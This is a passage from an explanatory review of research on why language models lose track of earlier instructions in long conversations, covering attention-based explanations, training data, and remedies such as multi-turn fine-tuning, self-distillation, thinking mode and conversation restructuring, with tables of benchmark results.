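### The attention account

A common explanation for these losses is that an instruction receives less attention as the conversation grows. Attention here is a calculation. Each time a language model produces a token, components called attention heads combine information from the tokens before it and give each one a weight. If *s*ⱼ is a head's score for how relevant token *j* is, the weight of that token is

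αⱼ = exp(*s*ⱼ) / Σ exp(*s*ᵢ),

where the sum runs over all the tokens so far. The weights therefore add up to 1. If every token had the same score, a 50-token instruction would get 10% of the weight in a 500-token conversation and 1% in a 5,000-token one. Real heads give tokens very different scores, so a relevant instruction can keep a large share even in a long text.

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) wrote 100 system prompts (instructions that a developer places before the conversation), such as "Always reply in French". They then had two copies of a model with different system prompts talk to each other for eight rounds. To measure compliance at a given round, they replaced the incoming message with a test question and checked the answer with a program.

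When two copies of Llama 2 chat 70B talked to each other, each followed its own system prompt less and less and gradually adopted the other's. GPT-3.5 Turbo's compliance fell less, by about 10%. To see whether attention fell too, Li and colleagues tracked one attention head in the much smaller Llama 2 7B over 12 conversations. The share of attention on the system prompt stayed roughly constant within each reply but dropped sharply from one turn to the next. If attention were simply being spread over more text, the share would have fallen smoothly. The researchers describe the declines in attention and compliance as a co-occurrence.

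They also intervened. Their method, split-softmax, takes the system prompt's share π and raises it to

π′ = π*ᵏ*, with *k* between 0 and 1,

then scales down the other weights so that the total is still 1. With *k* = 0.5, for example, a share of 4% becomes 20%. Llama 2 chat 70B then followed its system prompt better, at some cost to its score on a knowledge test. This shows that attention to an instruction affects compliance. It doesn't show that a loss of attention caused the original decline, because extra attention could help at any point. In fact, compared with repeating the system prompt, split-softmax worked better early in the conversation and worse later, when there should have been more lost attention to restore.

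Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured how much a prompt still affects a model's hidden states as more text follows it. The models read two different prompts, each followed by the same human-written text, so any difference between the hidden states along that text had to come from the prompts. After *t* tokens of the shared text, the difference had shrunk roughly in proportion to *t*^(−α), with α between about 0.55 and 0.7 beyond the first layers of trained models. At α = 0.6, each doubling of the text's length leaves about two thirds of the difference.

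Xiang then raised the attention scores of the prompt's tokens to compensate for the growing text. In early training checkpoints of Pythia, a family of small open models, this stopped the prompt's trace from fading, which is causal evidence for the account. The evidence from conversation is weaker, since compliance in chats with Qwen2.5 1.5B tended to rise, but not significantly. A constant boost worked as well as one that grew with the text, so the benefit seems to come from extra attention in general, as may also be true of split-softmax.

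Attention weights can also be misleading. Trained models often put a lot of weight on the very first token, although it carries little information. A system prompt comes first, so some of the attention measured on it may come from this effect. Among the audio models, Qwen2.5-Omni gave the message with the noise less attention than the other messages in a short conversation. In the longest conversation it gave that message more attention than the others, but its accuracy was lower. Xiao and colleagues conclude that attention plays a limited role in those failures.

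Other evidence is correlational. *Improving Multi-turn Dialogue Consistency with Self-Recall Thinking* (2026) reports that the attention to any single earlier turn shrinks as a dialogue grows, but this would be expected because attention weights always add up to 1. Han shows two failed replies in which Llama 3.2's attention was concentrated on the latest instruction, but successful replies might look similar.

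There is causal evidence that attention to an instruction affects whether a model follows it. But the evidence that fading attention explains why current chat models lose earlier information is mostly correlational, and the causal experiments used Llama 2, from 2023, and very small models. Outside researchers can't run these experiments on closed models because they can't access the attention weights.

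### Does single-turn training explain it?

Developers turn a text predictor into a chat model through post-training, which uses example conversations and ratings of the model's replies. Li and colleagues argue that models ultimately drift because they learn from continuous text and single exchanges but then have to hold long conversations. This is plausible, since training on single exchanges never penalises a model for breaking an instruction ten turns later, but they do not test it in their paper.

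The reversal between Llama 2 and Vicuna in MT-Eval offers some support for the idea that training on multi-turn examples helps, because Vicuna's extra training used real conversations. But the two families also differ in the content and method of their training, so the number of turns in the examples may not explain the reversal. In the experiment by Graf and colleagues, extra single-turn examples helped almost as much as multi-turn ones.

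Some fading also begins before any chat training. In the smallest Pythia model that Xiang followed through training, it began after roughly 0.3 to 1 billion tokens of ordinary text. Models with random parameters kept a prompt's trace longer than trained models did. A shortage of multi-turn chat examples can't explain this early fading, though fading doesn't necessarily mean that the model breaks an instruction. Post-training may reduce the problem, because the chat version of Llama 2 7B gave its system prompt more attention than the base version did.

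### Which open models are most exposed?

Copied mistakes should do the most damage to models that make many mistakes, as many small models do. Models also differ in how easily a bad history misleads them. With nine random labels, GPT-4 lost 11 points and the open models lost between 24 and 47. Size doesn't explain the differences among the open models, because Mistral 7B, the smallest of them, lost the least. It also lost the least when unrelated turns followed the document.

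*CoReflect* (2026), which presents a method for evaluating conversations, found that large and lightweight models were indistinguishable in short conversations, but that the gap between them widened in longer ones as models lost track of the task. Either accumulated mistakes or fading attention would produce this pattern.

An example in *Drift No More?* (2025) suggests that a small model can follow an instruction again after breaking it. Llama 3.1 8B broke a word limit at turns 2 and 3, while GPT-4.1 kept to it. After a reminder at turn 4, Llama complied again, although its overlong replies were still in the conversation. Llama could meet the limit, so the earlier request must have had too little influence. However, this is only one conversation, and the user had also been making conflicting style requests.

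Short context windows could hurt some open models more than others. Llama 2's 4,096-token window would fill up quickly in a long chat, and people who run newer models on their own computers sometimes set a smaller window to save memory. If earlier turns are cut off, performance should drop suddenly once a conversation reaches a certain length. But averaging over conversations of different lengths would make the drop look like a gradual decline, which could be mistaken for forgetting.

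Chat formatting is another possible cause. An open-weight model needs particular markers between messages, and these differ between model families. Companies that sell access to closed models add the markers automatically, but someone who runs an open model may use the wrong ones. One misplaced marker might do little harm in a single-turn test, but the same error at every message could make the model confuse who wrote what. Kwan and colleagues used each model's own format, so formatting is unlikely to explain the reversals in MT-Eval, but their test can't show how much a wrong format would reduce performance. Running the same conversations with correct and incorrect markers would measure this directly, and a single-turn control would show whether the damage grows with the number of turns.

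## What reduces the loss?

A remedy can raise a model's score in conversation without reducing how much it loses compared with single messages. Suppose a model scores 80 on single messages and 50 in conversation, and extra training raises these scores to 90 and 60. The user gets better replies, but the gap between the two scores is still 30 points. Researchers therefore need to run a single-turn control before and after applying a remedy to tell whether it reduces the loss.

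### More conversations in training

Most open training data consists of single exchanges, so an obvious remedy is to add conversations. Graf and colleagues, who built the TurnWiseEval benchmark, also built TurnWiseData, a method that turns ordinary prompts into conversations:

1. Take a prompt that someone once sent to a chatbot.
2. Have GPT-4.1 write other user messages from that prompt alone. Some rephrase it, as a user unhappy with the first answer might, and others ask related questions.
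3. Stack these messages in front of the original prompt, for a total of two to eight user messages.
4. Have a language model write the replies.

GPT-4.1 writes each message separately, so no model has to play the user turn by turn, which would be slower and could drift off topic.

Graf and colleagues used the conversations in two kinds of training on Olmo 3 7B, a small open model. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts a model's parameters so that it becomes more likely to write the replies in a set of examples. Preference training uses pairs of replies to the same prompt and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. In the results below, a Self score of 50 would mean that a conversation does no harm to the model's replies, and MMLU is a knowledge test:

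| Training | Self score | AlpacaEval | TurnWiseEval, against GPT-4 | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, original data | 30.1 | 23.9 | 10.0 | 81.3 | 66.7 |
| With 10,000 TurnWiseData conversations | 42.9 | 25.1 | 24.1 | 76.7 | 61.4 |
| Preference training, no conversations added | 35.0 | 42.8 | 37.4 | 82.6 | 68.0 |
| With 10,000 TurnWiseData conversations | 41.2 | 43.8 | 39.1 | 81.5 | 68.3 |
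| With 20,000 mixed conversations | 44.2 | 44.7 | 43.4 | 82.8 | 68.0 |

Fine-tuning on 10,000 conversations raised the Self score by 12.8 points and nearly removed the difference between AlpacaEval and its multi-turn version, but it lowered IFEval by 4.6 points and MMLU by 5.3. Graf and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning passes on the weaknesses of the models that wrote the example replies. Preference training raised the Self score by at most 9.2 points but left the single-turn scores almost unchanged. Every Self score stayed below 50, so neither method eliminated the loss.

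Extra single-turn examples raised the fine-tuned model's Self score almost as much. The method is also unlikely to teach a model to remember earlier turns, because the last message in each TurnWiseData conversation makes sense on its own and a model can learn to answer it well while ignoring the rest. The mixed data also includes conversations in which a language model plays the user and changes its earlier instructions. Replying to these does require the history, but TurnWiseEval can't detect an improvement in recall.

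An earlier attempt, *Parrot* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023), used training dialogues in which later messages depend on earlier ones. The researchers trained a model on real chats to write user messages as people do, with pronouns and omissions that only make sense in context. They then had this model chat with ChatGPT to produce 40,000 dialogues of about nine turns each. For preference training, they added 30,000 deliberately bad replies that ignored the history, guessed what a pronoun meant or linked it to the wrong thing. Their 13B model, based on LLaMA, improved by up to 7.2% on multi-turn tests. The final score was the average of GPT-4's grades for every turn, so the gain may partly reflect better replies in general.

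### Using the model's single-turn answers as the target

Tests by Laban and colleagues suggest a more direct kind of training. A model that fails when a problem is split across several turns often solves it when the same pieces are given together in a list, so its answers to the list can serve as training targets for the multi-turn version.

*Found in Conversation* does this in two stages, using school maths problems like the one about Jay's snowballs. Supervised fine-tuning first teaches the model to hold back until it has enough information, for example by asking how many snowballs Jay makes in an hour. In the second stage, the model being trained (the student) goes through the conversation and writes its own replies, while a copy of the original model (the teacher) gets the list. Training then reduces

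loss = average of JS(*p*, *q*) over the tokens of the final answer,

where *p* and *q* are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to each possible next token. JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ and is 0 when they are identical.

The researchers measured success by the share of the original gap that the training closed:

recovery rate = (new piecemeal score − old piecemeal score) / (old list score − old piecemeal score)

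This rate only means something if the single-turn score stays about the same. The general improvement in the opening example would count as a recovery of 33%. These are the results on maths problems for five open models:

| Model | List, before | List, after | Piecemeal, before | Piecemeal, after | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.2 | 52.6 | 39.2 | 60.4 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.5 | 72.3 | 44.7 | 71.7 | 100% |
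| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.0 | 82.6 | 58.9 | 78.7 | 76% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 82.2 | 77.8 | 54.4 | 77.1 | 82% |
| Phi-4 14B | 89.4 | 88.0 | 61.2 | 82.4 | 75% |

The 3B model closed the gap but lost 7.6 points on the list form. The researchers suggest that a model this small has little spare capacity for new behaviour. The larger models lost at most 4.4 points, which is within the margin of error for a test of only about 100 problems.

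Most of the improvement came from the second stage. For Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuning alone raised the piecemeal score only from 44.7 to 55.6, because the model then held back from answering too often. When the 3B model learned from the stronger Llama 3.1 8B in the standard way, its score fell from 39.2 to 30.7, perhaps because the teacher also loses track of the conversation.

A short extra round of fine-tuning, at most six hours on one A100 graphics processor, made the trained models much better at database queries and tool calls. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 31.4 to 62.0 on database queries, close to its original list score of 65.4. Two of the models beat their original single-turn scores on tool calls. Part of the gain came from learning the required answer format during the extra round.

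Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MAIGO*, target the model's own earlier replies. While the student answers a message in the middle of a conversation, the teacher gets the same user messages with all the previous replies deleted. For the final answer, the teacher also gets the complete problem. About a fifth of the training steps use whole problems, to protect single-turn ability. These are averages over maths, tool calls, database queries and Python, and the recovery rates, calculated from them, use the whole form as the control:

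| Model | Whole, before | Whole, after | Piecemeal, before | Piecemeal, after | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 66.0 | 67.5 | 43.5 | 58.2 | 65% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 79.3 | 78.6 | 52.8 | 66.1 | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.2 | 73.6 | 50.7 | 66.1 | 75% |

Supervised fine-tuning barely raised the 7B model's score, to 53.0. With the same number of training steps, two forms of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, raised it to 55.2 and 57.6.

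The two studies' set-ups differ too much for MAIGO's lower recovery rates to show that it is the weaker method. Before any training, Qwen2.5 7B scored 42.4 on tool calls in one study and 17.8 in the other. MAIGO's results are more precise because they come from about 2,600 problems and four training runs per model. The main results use a separate set of trained parameters for each task, but a single set trained on all four tasks did just as well on the 7B model (68.3 piecemeal and 78.3 whole).

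Reinforcement learning can do better if it also rewards a model for declining to answer when it is too early. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025) reports that models trained this way kept about 75% of their list score in piecemeal conversations, and about 90% in maths. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept about 60%.

### Thinking before replying

Many open models have a thinking mode, which costs no training. Xu and colleagues compared the settings on COMPLEXIF's program-checked tasks:

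| Model | Setting | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | Thinking off | 16.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Thinking on | 28.0% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | Thinking off | 22.3% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | Thinking on | 37.6% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Low effort | 12.7% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | High effort | 23.1% |

Thinking raised the Qwen models' scores by 12 to 15 points, while increasing their size from 4B to 27B added only about 7. The 9B model with thinking beat the 27B model without it. Thinking also lengthened replies from about 700 tokens to between 5,300 and 6,100. Each token takes about a third as much computation on the 9B model as on the 27B one, so the 9B model with thinking needs roughly two and a half to three times as much computation per reply as the 27B model without it.

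The right settings also help. When Xu and colleagues turned randomness off, Qwen3.5 9B got stuck repeating itself on 73% of tasks and never answered them. With the developer's recommended settings, this happened on 2%. Thinking accounts for some of the closed models' lead in the benchmark's main ranking, because Claude and Gemini ran with it on and nearly all the open models ran with it off.

These gains are little evidence about memory, because models tested on COMPLEXIF met early constraints as often as late ones. Xu and colleagues suggest that thinking lets a model plan around its constraints and check them before it replies. Planning and checking should help just as much when all the constraints come in one message.

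Ye and colleagues provide better evidence about lost information. In Hy-MultiTurn, thinking raised the overall score of five large models by 7.1 to 14.0 points. The average gain, calculated from the published scores, depended heavily on the type of task:

| Task type | Average gain from thinking |
|---|---|
| Object localisation | 20.5 |
| Constraint memory | 18.1 |
| Precise execution | 13.1 |
| Reference resolution | 7.3 |
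| Constraint synthesis | 3.2 |
| Action suppression | 0.9 |

The gain on constraint memory suggests that thinking helps a model find a fact mentioned in passing, such as the cat hair on the couch. Thinking made almost no difference on tasks where the model should withhold an action. On constraint synthesis, where prices and other values keep changing, Kimi K2.5 scored 49.9 with thinking and 59.3 without it.

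Laban and colleagues, however, found in 2025 that the two reasoning models in their piecemeal test, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost 36% and 39% of their single-turn scores, about the same as the other models. The reasoning models' replies were also a third longer on average than the others', and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions about details the user had not yet given.

Part of the disagreement comes from what the studies measure. Xu and Ye compare the same model's multi-turn score with and without thinking, while Laban's team compares single-turn and multi-turn scores across different models. A model can improve its single-turn and multi-turn scores and still lose the same share of its single-turn score when the task is spread over several turns. On Python tasks, DeepSeek-R1 had the second-highest score of the 15 models when problems were given piecemeal (70.9), but it scored 99.4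 when they were given whole.

The tasks differ too. By the last message of a COMPLEXIF or Hy-MultiTurn conversation, the model has all the information it needs, and thinking gives it a chance to combine that information. In the piecemeal test, errors start when the model answers before the user has finished, and thinking can't supply a number the user hasn't given. The tiny gain on action suppression fits this explanation, because the mistake there is also acting too soon.

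The age of the models is a weaker explanation, because DeepSeek-V3.2, a newer reasoning model, still lost over a third of its score in the test by Liu and colleagues. None of these studies tested the same model with thinking on and off in both the single-turn and piecemeal forms, which would show directly whether thinking narrows the gap.

### Changing what the model receives

Software around the model can also repeat the user's earlier requests. Laban and colleagues tried this in two ways. In the "recap" version, the conversation runs as usual, and then one last message restates all the fragments. In the "snowball" version, every message repeats all the fragments so far. These are average scores on four tasks:

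| Model | List | Piecemeal | Recap | Snowball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 84.4 | 50.4 | 66.5 | 61.8 |
| GPT-4o | 90.9 | 59.1 | 76.6 | 65.3 |

The recap recovered about half of the gap to the list form, and snowballing recovered between a fifth and a third. The recap is hard to use in practice because the software can't identify the last message in advance. Snowballing avoids this problem but makes the input longer. By the fifth message, the user has stated 15 fragments, counting repeats, instead of five.

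With the recap, the last message contains everything the model needs, as in the list form, yet GPT-4o mini scores 18 points lower. Forgetting can't explain this remaining loss, so it must come from the earlier conversation, most likely from the model's own premature answers. A user can avoid both problems by copying all the requirements into a new chat.

Deleting the model's replies from the history is an even simpler change. Zheng and colleagues tested this on finished conversations, using a model they had not yet trained. Accuracy rose from 17% to 54% on tool calls, from 60% to 78% on maths and from 38% to 43% on database queries. The gain on Python, from 74% to 80%, could be chance. On average, deletion did slightly better than their training, although the scoring differed. A similar change in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested on models that included Grok 4.5, gained only 2.7 points.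 A model's own replies may reduce its accuracy more when the model is small, but the two tests also differ in other ways. Deletion also removes text that a later request may depend on.

A more selective approach identifies which earlier turns matter. *GraphIF* (Li, Lin and colleagues, AAAI 2026) represents a conversation as a graph. Each turn is a point, and labelled arrows connect the new request to the earlier turns it depends on. Suppose the first message requires every reply to end with a certain sentence, and the user now asks for a shorter version of the tenth reply. One arrow then leads to turn 1, labelled as a lasting constraint, and another to turn 10, labelled as the text to change.

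A language model finds these links one at a time until it decides that none are left. The software describes them in words, and the model uses this description to correct a first draft of its reply. The researchers tested this on conversations of more than 20 turns, which they made by joining dialogues from MT-Eval. These are the shares of replies that met every constraint:

| Model | Alone | With GraphIF |
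|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 9.6% | 46.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 51.3% | 77.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 75.7% | 82.2% |

The smallest model gained the most, and the 7B model with GraphIF slightly beat the 14B model without it. The description of the links matters, since the 7B model reached only 63.5% when given just the text of the relevant turns. Finding all the links in a single step was worse than using no added method (21.7%). Two memory systems that store conversation summaries and look them up later were also worse (30.9% and 16.5%).

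But GraphIF is slow. Even a request with one link takes about five model calls instead of one: two to find the link, one to decide that the search is over, one for the draft and one for the correction. Li and colleagues don't report how many tokens it uses, and they have no single-turn control. GraphIF also improved compliance with constraints in the newest message, so some of the gain may come from writing a second draft.

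Telling the model to wait does not seem to be enough. *Found in Conversation* tested four methods that require no training, including a standing instruction to wait until all the information has been given. These methods helped a little at best, and some lowered the score.

### Which remedies close the gap?

For small open models, training on the model's own single-turn answers is the only method that has clearly closed most of the gap while largely preserving single-turn ability. The evidence comes from two studies that each tested three models between 3B and 8B, and both included Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. There is less evidence for mid-sized models, with one test at 13B, one at 14B and none above that.

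Even this result comes from conversations in which simulated users reveal one problem bit by bit and almost never change their minds. Much of the loss in these conversations comes from the model answering too early. Neither study tested whether a trained model would still write three paragraphs at turn 50 if the user had asked for them at turn 1. Running the trained models on SEQUOR's 50-turn conversations would test this.

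Thinking mode, GraphIF and Parrot have raised multi-turn scores, but their tests had no control to show whether the gap between single-turn and multi-turn performance narrowed. TurnWiseData was tested with such a control and narrowed the gap, but on requests that don't require the model to remember anything. For someone who just wants better replies from a 9B model, thinking mode is the easiest of these to try, and it hardly matters whether it also improves single-turn replies.
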